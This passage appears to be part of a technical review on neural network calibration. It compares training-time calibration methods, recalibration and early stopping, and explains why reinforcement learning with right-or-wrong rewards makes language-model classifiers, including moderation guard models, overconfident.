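How much data to hold out depends on the method. Zhao and colleagues used held-out sets of three sizes to recalibrate an ImageNet model with an initial ECE of 12.8%. These three methods have no settings to tune, so tuning on the test data can't have inflated their results.

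| Held-out images | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.9% | 33.5% | 43.4% |
| 5,000 | 2.8% | 6.8% | 10.9% |
| 25,000 | 6.9% | 3.3% | 4.7% |

With 500 images, at least half of the 1,000 classes have no example, and the two methods that correct each class made the model's calibration far worse than before. Temperature scaling, which estimates only one number, already helped at that size. It did worse with 25,000 images than with 5,000, which more data alone shouldn't cause, so its exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The other two methods did better than temperature scaling only when they had about 25 images per class.

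## Does training for calibration cost accuracy?

Unlike recalibration, training-time calibration changes the model itself, so it can raise or lower any network's accuracy. It can also make the model worse at separating the cases, and later recalibration cannot repair this.

### How the methods lower confidence

Classifiers usually train on log loss with *hard labels*, which set the target to 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The loss on a training image keeps falling as the probability the network assigns to its true class approaches 1. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Post-Hoc Reversal* that once a network classifies an image correctly, scaling up the weights of its last layer lowers the loss further. This makes the network more confident about everything, including new images it gets wrong.

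*Label smoothing* replaces the hard label *y* with a mixture of that label and equal probabilities for all *C* classes:

$$\tilde y=(1-\lambda)\,y+\frac{\lambda}{C}$$

The mixing weight λ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). With ten classes and a λ of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the true class's score is about 4.5 above the other scores, and a larger gap increases the loss.

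If a case's true class probabilities are *q*, the expected loss is lowest when the network outputs (1 − λ)*q* + λ/*C* rather than *q*. For the three groups in the 1,000-case example, with true rates of 0.95, 0.20 and 0.02, those outputs are 0.905, 0.23 and 0.068. The predicted labels and the order of the groups stay the same, so a network with unlimited data would lose no accuracy or refinement, but it would be underconfident. Label smoothing improves calibration only because real networks are overconfident, and smoothing partly offsets this.

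An *entropy penalty* works in a similar way. It subtracts a multiple of the prediction's entropy from the log loss:

$$\text{log loss}-\alpha H(p),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Entropy is highest when all classes have the same probability, so subtracting it favours less confident predictions.

*Focal loss* changes how much each image counts. If *p* is the probability that the network gives to the true class, the loss is

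$$-(1-p)^\gamma\log p$$

With a γ of 3 and a *p* of 0.9, focal loss multiplies the logarithm by 0.001. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers ordinary log loss by about 0.095 but focal loss by only about 0.0001, so more confidence gains almost nothing. Focal loss distorts the probabilities more than label smoothing does. In a two-class case with a true rate of 0.95, the expected focal loss is lowest at a stated probability of about 0.69. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) objects to both methods because neither uses a proper score.

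*Mixup* changes the images as well as the labels. It blends two random training examples in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". The network therefore trains mostly on targets below 1. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* compares this to label smoothing that varies by example, and notes that the extra data makes training require more computation.

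The last approach adds an explicit calibration penalty to the usual loss. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, sort each batch of predictions into four groups, according to whether they are accurate or inaccurate and certain or uncertain. A prediction counts as uncertain if its entropy is above a threshold, which they set from the first few rounds of training. The penalty is

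$$\log\Bigl(1+\frac{n_{AU}+n_{IC}}{n_{AC}+n_{IU}}\Bigr)$$

where $n_{AU}$ is the number of accurate but uncertain predictions, $n_{IC}$ the number of inaccurate but certain ones, and so on. Since a network can't learn from counts that jump by whole numbers, Krishnan and Tickoo replace them with smooth approximations. If a batch of 100 has 15 predictions in the two bad groups, the penalty is log(100/85), or about 0.16.

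This penalty lowers confidence in wrong predictions only. Making every prediction less certain would increase the penalty, because accurate, certain predictions would become accurate, uncertain ones. But a network that classifies 99% of its training images correctly makes few wrong predictions for the penalty to act on.

### What happens to accuracy and refinement

Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*, tested four of these methods on five image datasets. They measured refinement by how well a model's confidence separates its correct predictions from its incorrect ones. Their measure, the *correctness AUC*, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. This differs in an important way from the refinement error in a proper score.

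The table shows the change from ordinary training in percentage points, accuracy first and correctness AUC second. STL-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes, and CUB-200 contains 200 bird species. The networks are DenseNet-121 for the two CIFAR sets, VGG-16 for STL-10 and ResNet-50 for the other two datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | CUB-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
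| Label smoothing | −0.2 / −18.6 | −0.8 / −5.7 | 0.0 / −1.2 | −0.3 / −0.9 | +0.2 / −1.6 |
| Entropy penalty | −0.1 / +0.7 | −0.5 / −0.3 | −0.6 / −0.1 | −0.3 / −0.7 | 0.0 / −0.4 |
| Mixup | +0.3 / −3.1 | +0.5 / −1.3 | +0.8 / −1.0 | +1.2 / −1.8 | +0.9 / −0.3 |
| Focal loss | −0.5 / −0.4 | −0.6 / −0.5 | −0.9 / −1.3 | −0.9 / −1.4 | −1.4 / −1.6 |

The ECE improved in 16 of these 20 comparisons. Accuracy rose with mixup and fell with focal loss on every dataset, and hardly changed with the other two methods. The correctness AUC fell in 19 of the 20 comparisons.

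The worst case is label smoothing on CIFAR-10. On one network, accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 95.4%, but the correctness AUC fell from 92.1% to 73.6%. This means that if we pick one right and one wrong prediction at random, the wrong one has the higher confidence about 26% of the time, up from 8%. A system that passes its least confident predictions to a person would let many more mistakes through. The correctness AUC also fell by 15 and 20 points on the other two networks that Singh and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, although accuracy rose on one of them.

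Their explanation starts from a simple fact about the ECE. If a model is overconfident in every bin, the gaps all have the same sign, and

$$\text{ECE}=\text{average confidence}-\text{accuracy}$$

Anything that lowers average confidence by two points therefore lowers the ECE by two points, as long as every bin stays overconfident. This holds even if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Singh and colleagues then rewrite accuracy in terms of the correctness AUC and conclude that better separation should also reduce the ECE. That step looks mistaken, because their formula measures how accurately predictions can be sorted into right and wrong at various cut-offs, not the share of predictions that are right.

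The correctness AUC can also fall when a model improves. Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes with low confidence and 50 with high confidence. If a better model fixes the first 50, only the confident mistakes remain, and they are harder to tell from correct predictions. Something like this may have happened with mixup, which improved the Brier score on all five datasets even though the ECE got slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and CUB-200. That suggests its refinement error fell, which is the opposite of what the correctness AUC implies.

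With label smoothing, ECE on CIFAR-100 was almost the same as with ordinary training (8.2% and 8.5%), but the Brier score, summed over all classes, rose from 0.307 to 0.330. Since ECE barely changed, the higher Brier score reflects a real loss of information in the network. One likely reason is that the smoothed target is the same for every training image. With hard labels, the score gap for an easy image can keep growing and end up larger than the gap for a difficult one, but label smoothing pulls both towards the same value.

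Results were similar on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new test images collected in the same way as the originals. Label smoothing cut the ECE of a VGG-16 network from 11.3% to 6.8% and slightly raised its accuracy, but lowered its correctness AUC from 86.2% to 77.4%.

### Separate the classes first

*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem and proposes RefCal, which trains in two stages. The first stage trains only the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called its *representation*. A *contrastive loss* pulls representations of images from the same class together and pushes those from different classes apart. The second stage freezes this part and trains a simple classifier on the representations, using any of the calibration losses. Since the representations no longer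 change, the calibration loss can't reduce the separation between classes.

The first stage aims to make the following quantity small, where $z_i$ is an image's representation, $z_p$ belongs to another image of the same class and $z_n$ to an image of a different class:

$$\sum_i\Bigl(\min_p\tfrac12\lVert z_i-z_p\rVert^2-\min_n\tfrac12\lVert z_i-z_n\rVert^2\Bigr)$$

The first term is the distance to the nearest image of the same class, and the second is the distance to the nearest image of any other class. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues prove that an existing contrastive loss is always larger than this quantity, so they minimize that loss instead.

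These are some of the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100-LT, a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. The AUC here measures how well the model separates the classes, so it isn't comparable with the correctness AUC.

| Training | Accuracy | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.6% | 94.0% | 21.7% |
| Label smoothing | 47.8% | 92.1% | 9.2% |
| Mixup | 52.9% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
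| RefCal, ordinary loss | 58.5% | 96.2% | 13.8% |
| RefCal, label smoothing | 58.9% | 96.7% | 8.8% |
| RefCal, mixup | 56.4% | 96.4% | 18.8% |

The upper half of the table only partly supports the claim that calibration methods harm refinement. Label smoothing and a variant of it lowered the AUC, but mixup and two methods based on focal loss raised it.

The accuracy gain of about 11 points probably comes from the contrastive stage, which ran for 1,000 passes through the data and which people already used to improve accuracy. The gain was much smaller on the ordinary CIFAR-100 (2.2 points) and on an unbalanced version of ImageNet (0.4 points). Comparing the RefCal rows for the ordinary loss and for label smoothing is more useful, because both use a contrastive first stage. In that comparison, label smoothing improved the ECE by five points without reducing accuracy or AUC. This fits the idea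 that label smoothing does harm by changing the representations.

Combining the method with mixup on the ordinary CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 74.8% and raised the ECE from 5.5% to 27.0%. Small differences in these tables are weak evidence. In one table, accuracy falls from 47.6% to 45.4% after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling can't lower accuracy, so the two figures presumably come from different training runs.

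Horowitz and Gal's method, NeSCal, keeps ordinary log loss and adds a penalty when the network gives different predictions to images with similar representations. Suppose two similar images both have an 80% chance of a correct label, and the network's confidence is 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other. Averaging the two gives 0.8 for both, which removes the error. If its confidence is 0.9 for both, averaging changes nothing. The penalty therefore reduces errors that differ between similar images but leaves the overconfidence they share to temperature scaling.

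This makes NeSCal a good test of whether training-time calibration adds anything to recalibration. In seven of eight image and tabular settings, it had the lowest log loss of the training methods compared after temperature scaling. Without temperature scaling, its ECE was often worse than its competitors'. It also raised accuracy in nine of eleven settings (these eight plus three text tasks). Horowitz and Gal tuned each method's strength by log loss on held-out data, because strong smoothing can lower the ECE while making accuracy and log loss worse.

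### Refine, then calibrate

When training stops also affects both errors. Networks train in *epochs*, which are full passes through the training data. Developers usually use *early stopping*, which keeps the version from the epoch with the lowest loss on a held-out *validation set*. Berta and colleagues show in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that this method tends to pick the wrong epoch.

The validation loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, which usually reach their minimums at different times. Late in training, a network has already separated most of its training images and becomes increasingly confident about them. Its calibration error on new images rises, but its refinement error may still be falling. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

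| Epoch | Calibration error | Refinement error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 120 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Early stopping keeps epoch 80, when neither error is at its lowest. Recalibration then removes the calibration error and leaves a loss of 0.18. If we had kept epoch 120 and recalibrated it, the loss would have been 0.15. Calibration error shouldn't influence the choice of epoch, since recalibration can easily remove it afterwards.

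Berta and colleagues therefore suggest this procedure:

1. After each epoch, fit a temperature on the validation set and record the loss that remains.
2. Keep the epoch with the lowest remaining loss.
3. Apply temperature scaling to that version of the network.

The remaining loss is an estimate of the refinement error. Ideally, the correction would be the best possible one, but one more flexible than temperature scaling could fit the noise in the validation set and make the estimate too low. Berta and colleagues also wrote a faster routine for finding the temperature, because it has to be refitted after every epoch.

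The experiments used two kinds of network, each trained ten times on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Adding temperature scaling after ordinary early stopping clearly lowered test loss, and the new procedure lowered it further. Choosing the epoch by accuracy was less reliable.

They also tested a tree-based model and two neural networks on 196 tabular datasets. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 cases, the new procedure lowered the loss in most comparisons, while stopping on accuracy often led to a poor loss even after temperature scaling. The new procedure also frequently gave better accuracy and AUC than stopping on log loss. On smaller datasets the results were noisier, probably because a small validation set makes it hard to tell which epoch is best.

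A simple mathematical model explains why the two errors needn't conflict. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the features of each follow a normal distribution with the same covariance Σ but opposite means, μ and −μ. The true probability of the positive class is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-w^{*\top}x}},\qquad w^*=2\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

A logistic regression uses the same formula with its own weights *w*. Everything about its performance depends on two numbers:

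$$\text{confidence}=\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w},\qquad \text{expertise}=\frac{w^\top\Sigma w^*}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}$$

Confidence here means the length of the weight vector, so doubling the weights doubles it. Expertise depends only on the vector's direction. The error rate is Φ(−expertise/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the refinement error also depends only on expertise. The calibration error is zero when confidence equals expertise.

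A model with an expertise of 2, for example, has an error rate of 16% whatever its confidence. If its confidence is 4, it is overconfident, and temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 halves the weights and makes it perfectly calibrated. There is no tradeoff between accuracy and calibration in this model, because accuracy depends on the direction of the weights and we can always fix calibration by changing their length.

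Training can still make accuracy and calibration appear to compete. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on large weights, and the strength of this penalty affects both the direction and the length of the weight vector. The best strength for one usually isn't the best for the other, so choosing it by validation loss compromises between the two. In one example, with half as many features as training cases and a best possible error rate of 10%, choosing by refinement error and then recalibrating lowers the log loss by 2%. In other settings the reduction is as high as 25%.

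The data determine whether calibration error or refinement error reaches its minimum first. Calibration error usually does when most features are about equally informative, as in the image experiments. If only a few features are informative, refinement error does, and Berta and colleagues suggest that this may be the case in genomics. Stopping at the lowest loss would then mean training for too long.

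### When the ranking of models flips

Ranjan and colleagues had found a broader version of this problem a year earlier. They use the term *post-hoc reversal* for cases where one model is better than another before some correction but worse after it. They studied three corrections:

- temperature scaling;
- *weight averaging*, which averages a network's weights over the epochs of one training run;
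- *ensembling*, which averages the scores of networks from several runs.

Temperature scaling can reverse the ranking of models by loss but not by accuracy, because it never changes a predicted label. Weight averaging and ensembling can reverse both rankings.

Reversal was most common when many labels were wrong. Ranjan and colleagues used versions of CIFAR-10 that people had relabelled with different error rates, and satellite images of 62 types of land use. For each dataset, they compared the usual method, which picks the best epoch for the uncorrected network and then applies the corrections, with picking the epoch that is best after the corrections. The table shows the test error with weight averaging and temperature scaling.

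| Dataset | No correction | Epoch chosen before correction | Epoch chosen after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, about 0% wrong labels | 9.8% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, about 17% wrong | 28.6% | 27.1% | 24.8% |
| CIFAR-10, about 40% wrong | 46.8% | 46.1% | 44.1% |
| Satellite images | 43.2% | 42.7% | 39.9% |

The errors are high partly because the test labels also contain mistakes. With clean labels, it makes no difference whether the epoch is chosen before or after the corrections. With 17% wrong labels, choosing it afterward more than doubles the benefit of the corrections. With 40% wrong labels, the uncorrected network has its lowest error after about 5 epochs, while an ensemble of weight-averaged networks reaches its lowest after about 60.

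Ranjan and colleagues think this happens because networks learn useful patterns from correctly labelled images while also memorizing the mislabelled ones. After the first few epochs, the memorizing hurts more than the learning helps, so the uncorrected network gets worse. But its predictions switch class between epochs about twice as often for mislabelled training images as for correctly labelled ones. Averaging cancels much of this instability and keeps the useful patterns. Overconfidence also grows from epoch to epoch, which makes later versions look worse on raw loss than they would after temperature scaling.

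Choosing between epochs by raw loss or raw calibration is the same choice as the one between Model A and Model B. The early version is better calibrated, while the later one separates the cases better but is overconfident. With noisy labels, the early version often scores better before correction but worse after it. Other training settings can also reverse the ranking in this way. On the satellite images, keeping the learning rate (the size of each training step) constant gave the worst networks before correction but the best ones after it.

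### Training the model and the correction together

All these procedures still correct the probabilities after training. *Calibration in One Go* does both at once with a method called COG. It adds the correction to the network as an extra layer, or simply treats the existing last layer as the correction, and trains everything on the same data with the same log loss. The only difference from ordinary training is that the correction learns more slowly:

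$$\theta_{\text{cal}}\leftarrow\theta_{\text{cal}}-\lambda_c\nabla L,\qquad \theta_{\text{net}}\leftarrow\theta_{\text{net}}-\lambda_f\nabla L,\qquad \lambda_c<\lambda_f$$

Here $\theta_{\text{cal}}$ and $\theta_{\text{net}}$ are the weights of the correction and of the rest of the network, ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to each set of weights, and the two λs are learning rates. In the main experiments, the last layer's learning rate was 20 to 100 times lower than the rest of the network's. This may help because scaling up the last layer is the easiest way for a network to become overconfident, and a low learning rate slows this.

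The table gives accuracy and log loss for a ResNet-101 network, averaged over five runs. COG is the version without an extra layer.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.8% / 0.32 | 90.5% / 0.64 | 65.0% / 2.98 |
| With temperature scaling | 95.8% / 0.19 | 90.5% / 0.38 | 65.0% / 1.78 |
| Label smoothing | 96.0% / 0.23 | 90.1% / 0.43 | 65.8% / 1.58 |
| COG | 95.8% / 0.16 | 89.9% / 0.38 | 70.5% / 1.08 |

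The CIFAR-100 result is not strong evidence that a network can gain accuracy and calibration together, because much of the gain could come from better training settings. The ordinary network trained with a tenth of COG's main learning rate, and only COG's rates were tuned. An accuracy of 65% is also low for this dataset, on which the ordinary DenseNet-121 in Singh and colleagues' experiments reached 79.6%. On CIFAR-10, COG was 0.6 points less accurate than the ordinary network and had the same log loss as temperature scaling. Matrix scaling after training did better than both on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 90.7% and a log loss of 0.28, but it failed badly on CIFAR-100.

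COG also did worse on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones. Its accuracy on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10 was 68.8%, compared with 74.3% for ordinary training. Its Brier score was also worse than that of the ordinary network with or without temperature scaling. Label smoothing lost almost no accuracy on these images.

So joint training is useful when separate corrections would be a burden, as in a network that predicts 40 facial attributes and would otherwise need 40 corrections. But joint training is weaker evidence that the trade-off between accuracy and calibration is avoidable than the much simpler experiments by Berta and colleagues. They chose a different epoch and fitted one temperature, which lowered the loss and often raised accuracy as well.

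Reducing calibration error doesn't have to increase refinement error. Some people infer a trade-off because the two add up to the Brier score, but Hebbalaguppe and colleagues point out that one must rise when the other falls only if the total stays the same, and the total can change. For image and tabular classifiers with enough validation data, developers can usually avoid the trade-off by choosing the model that separates the cases best and correcting its probabilities afterwards. If they instead pick a training method for its low ECE, the model does separate cases less well, as the label smoothing results on CIFAR-10 show, and a test of accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the loss.

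## Why can training make a language model more accurate but less calibrated?

A language model predicts text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. We can use it as a classifier by asking it a question with fixed answers, such as whether a message is "safe" or "unsafe", and comparing the probabilities of those answers. Developers often train the model further for such a task, but the training method that raises accuracy the most also tends to make the model almost certain of every answer it gives.

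### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to measure a language model's confidence in a label is to use its *token probability*. The user takes only the model's scores for the label tokens and converts them into probabilities with a softmax, as with any neural network. If the scores are 2 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is 0.82.

The model can also write its confidence as a number after its answer. This works for open questions, and with services that don't reveal token probabilities. But the number can depend on the answer's wording. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained to state its confidence gave different numbers for answers with the same meaning.

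A third option is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups' shares of the total. If 12 of 16 answers mean one thing and 4 mean another, the entropy is 0.56, which Yu and colleagues convert to a confidence of exp(−0.56), or 0.57. The method needs many answers to each question and a way to judge which ones match.

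Poor calibration in language models was a known problem before most of this work on training. *Guard models* are language models that screen users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 datasets, using token probabilities to measure confidence. Most of the models were overconfident, usually predicting with over 90% confidence. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for users' messages and 11.4% for replies. ECE also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard, the best-calibrated model on users' messages, had an ECE of 4.4% on one dataset and 33.8% on another.

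On *jailbreaks*, messages written to get around a chatbot's safety rules, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. It must have been underconfident much of the time, because overconfidence can account for at most 13 points of that ECE. An F1 of 92.8% implies an accuracy of at least 87%, and a model that is right 87% of the time can be overconfident by at most 13 points.

Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked best for replies. For users' messages, they had more success with *contextual calibration*, which needs no labelled data. This method measures the model's preference for one label on an input without content, then corrects for that preference.

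### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours certainty

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the model on questions with their correct labels and minimize log loss on the label, as they would for any other classifier. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

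The usual algorithm, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If six of eight answers are right, each right answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones.

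To see why the two methods affect confidence differently, take a set of questions that the model can't tell apart. Answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for 30%. If the model answers A with probability *p*, its expected reward is

$$0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p$$

which is highest at *p* = 1. Log loss is lowest at *p* = 0.7, because it is a proper score. The reward pays for choosing the better answer every time, which is also the best policy for accuracy, but the probability of A then no longer shows how likely A is to be right.

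Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed this on competition mathematics in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. As they used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They also prove that a model can earn the maximum reward by giving all its probability to a single text. They acknowledge in an appendix that any mixture of correct texts would earn just as much, so the reward doesn't require the model to settle on one wording.

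### The same models, trained both ways

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared the two methods on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and separately on 500 messages from OpenAI's content moderation data. They also tested each trained model on a related dataset that wasn't used in training: OpenBookQA, another multiple-choice test, or XSTest, which contains unsafe messages and safe ones that look dangerous.

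The table gives accuracy and ECE, both in percent. The last column is for a remedy that Yaldiz and colleagues propose.

| Test and model size | Untuned | Supervised | Reinforcement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, 1.7B | 67.5 / 29.9 | 68.6 / 7.4 | 73.7 / 24.4 | 73.7 / 16.0 |
| CommonsenseQA, 4B | 77.0 / 21.0 | 79.1 / 8.8 | 81.8 / 17.0 | 79.2 / 12.9 |
| CommonsenseQA, 8B | 80.5 / 16.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 | 82.4 / 10.6 |
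| OpenBookQA, 1.7B | 78.8 / 19.0 | 79.2 / 4.6 | 86.2 / 11.5 | 88.3 / 5.3 |
| OpenBookQA, 4B | 88.4 / 10.7 | 89.8 / 4.8 | 92.8 / 6.7 | 93.7 / 1.9 |
| OpenBookQA, 8B | 91.6 / 7.2 | 91.8 / 4.3 | 94.4 / 4.9 | 95.6 / 1.8 |
| OpenAI moderation, 1.7B | 82.2 / 16.2 | 83.7 / 3.5 | 87.8 / 12.2 | 88.6 / 8.7 |
| OpenAI moderation, 4B | 74.1 / 24.3 | 87.5 / 5.3 | 89.0 / 11.0 | 89.6 / 7.1 |
| OpenAI moderation, 8B | 81.8 / 17.3 | 88.1 / 3.9 | 88.8 / 10.7 | 88.5 / 7.1 |
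| XSTest, 1.7B | 74.9 / 23.0 | 76.0 / 11.9 | 79.8 / 20.2 | 80.0 / 15.5 |
| XSTest, 4B | 80.9 / 18.2 | 86.2 / 8.3 | 87.8 / 12.2 | 87.6 / 8.9 |
| XSTest, 8B | 83.6 / 15.5 | 86.8 / 6.8 | 86.2 / 13.5 | 88.7 / 6.4 |

Reinforcement learning produced a more accurate model than supervised tuning in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but a less calibrated one in all 12. On average, its models were 2.8 points more accurate, but their expected calibration error was 7 points higher. The accuracy lead shrank as the models grew, from 5 points for the smallest to 1.3 for the largest. Yaldiz and colleagues chose the best version of each model using the test data, so all the trained models probably look slightly better than they are.

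After reinforcement learning, the smallest moderation model was 87.8% accurate, and its ECE was equal to its error rate, 12.2%. This happens when a model is almost 100% confident in every answer. A platform that sent all messages with a confidence below 0.9 to a human moderator would send hardly any, and nearly all of the model's mistakes would go uncorrected.

Reinforcement learning still lowered the ECE compared with the untuned model in every row. The untuned models were already almost certain of everything, so their ECE fell when training reduced their mistakes. Models trained with reinforcement learning are therefore less calibrated than those trained with supervised tuning, but not always less calibrated than the untuned models.

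Recalibration with isotonic regression also cut the ECE of the smallest moderation model, from 12.2% to 4.8%, close to the 3.5% from supervised tuning. The model remained 4 points more accurate if it kept its original labels. But a low ECE doesn't show that the corrected confidence helps anyone find the mistakes, and Yaldiz and colleagues report no other measure for the recalibrated models.

### Where the uncertainty goes

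Yaldiz and colleagues ran two experiments to find out why reinforcement learning didn't fix the overconfidence. They first sampled 64 answers to each question from the untuned models. In 95% to nearly 100% of these answers, the token that gives the decision had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right. Reinforcement learning makes some of the answers a model already gives more likely, so it had almost no answers with lower confidence to reinforce.

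They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different answer. The decision changed in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision was again almost certain. The decision token repeats the conclusion of the reasoning before it.

A formula shows where the uncertainty has gone. If *x* is the question and *z* a piece of reasoning, the overall probability of a label is

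$$P(\text{label}\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,P(\text{label}\mid x,z)$$

Suppose a model reasons before it classifies an input, and 7 in 10 of its responses end with "unsafe" and 3 in 10 with "safe". The overall probability of "unsafe" is about 0.7, but once the reasoning is written, the decision token has a probability near 1 in every response. The uncertainty is in which reasoning the model writes, and only repeated sampling reveals it.

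The table is a less direct comparison of training methods than it seems, because the reward-trained models reasoned before answering, while the supervised models had only a single token in which to express their uncertainty. Comparing the two with reasoning in both, or in neither, would show how much of the difference comes from the reward itself.

The remedy is to keep training the reasoning with GRPO but train the decision token with a log loss that has its own target. The target gives the chosen label a probability of 1 if the answer is right, and gives all the labels equal probability if it is wrong. This lowered the ECE in all 12 comparisons with plain reinforcement learning, by up to 8.4 points, and average accuracy was slightly higher. Supervised tuning was still better calibrated in nine of the 12.

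One reason is that the targets are themselves overconfident. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and there are *K* labels, the loss is lowest at a confidence of

$$p+\frac{1-p}{K}$$

With two labels, an answer that is right 80% of the time should get a confidence of 0.8, but training on the loss pushes the confidence towards 0.9. For the largest model on the moderation data, this effect alone would make the average confidence about 6 points too high, and the measured ECE was 7.1%. On OpenBookQA, where each question has four options, it would make the average confidence only about 1 point too high, and the measured ECE was 1.8%.

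### Do the two proofs contradict each other?

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and to include that number in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier score from the usual reward. If *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$r-(q-r)^2$$

It might seem that a model could exploit this by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which has a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. For an answer with a probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *p*, because the Brier score is proper. The expected reward is then

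$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

The expected reward increases with *p*, the probability that the answer is right, so a model earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. A deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

The proof works for any bounded proper score if correctness has enough weight. It doesn't work for log loss. With log loss in place of the Brier score, an answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer would still get 0, so the model would do better to answer wrongly whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

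Damani and colleagues tested their reward by training two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and one on mathematics. The table gives accuracy and ECE.

| Trained on | Tested on | Untuned | Right-or-wrong reward | With Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% / 0.53 | 63.0% / 0.37 | 62.1% / 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Other tasks | 53.3% / 0.40 | 53.9% / 0.46 | 56.2% / 0.21 |
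| Mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1% / 0.39 | 72.9% / 0.26 | 72.7% / 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Other tasks | 47.8% / 0.45 | 52.5% / 0.49 | 50.9% / 0.25 |

The new reward lowered accuracy by less than a point on the tasks used in training and had mixed effects on other tasks. The right-or-wrong reward made the model less calibrated than the untuned model, but only on tasks not used in training.

Damani and colleagues also trained a second language model to estimate whether the first one's answers were right. On the training tasks, this did about as well as the new reward, with a Brier score of 0.22 against 0.21 on HotpotQA and 0.15 against 0.17 on mathematics. The second model does not change the answers, so accuracy stays the same, but the user has to run two large models. The version trained on HotpotQA also did worse than the new reward on other tasks, with a Brier score of 0.27 against 0.21.

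Ma and colleagues seem to prove the opposite. They consider a single question and average over all the answers a model might give. Let *c* be the average confidence and *a* the share of right answers. A penalty ℓ(*c*, *a*) measures the gap between them. They show that, for an overconfident model, the direction of training that reduces the penalty conflicts with the one that raises accuracy. Their measure of how well the two directions agree is

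$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(r,\varphi)$$

where φ is the confidence of an individual answer and Cov is the covariance. The derivative is positive when the model is overconfident. The covariance is positive if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. The product is then negative, so a small step that improves calibration lowers accuracy. Intuitively, training reduces average confidence by making the confident answers rarer, and those are more often right.

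However, the proof treats *a* as a fixed target, although *a* also changes as the model learns. An overconfident model can close the gap by becoming more accurate as well as by becoming less confident. If the penalty is the squared gap (*c* − *a*)² and we include this effect, the measure becomes

$$2(c-a)\,\bigl[\text{Var}(r)-\text{Cov}(r,\varphi)\bigr]$$

Since confidence lies between 0 and 1, the covariance can't exceed the variance of *r*. They are equal only if every right answer has a confidence of 1 and every wrong one a confidence of 0, and such a model isn't overconfident. The measure is therefore positive for an overconfident model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, which removes the conflict.

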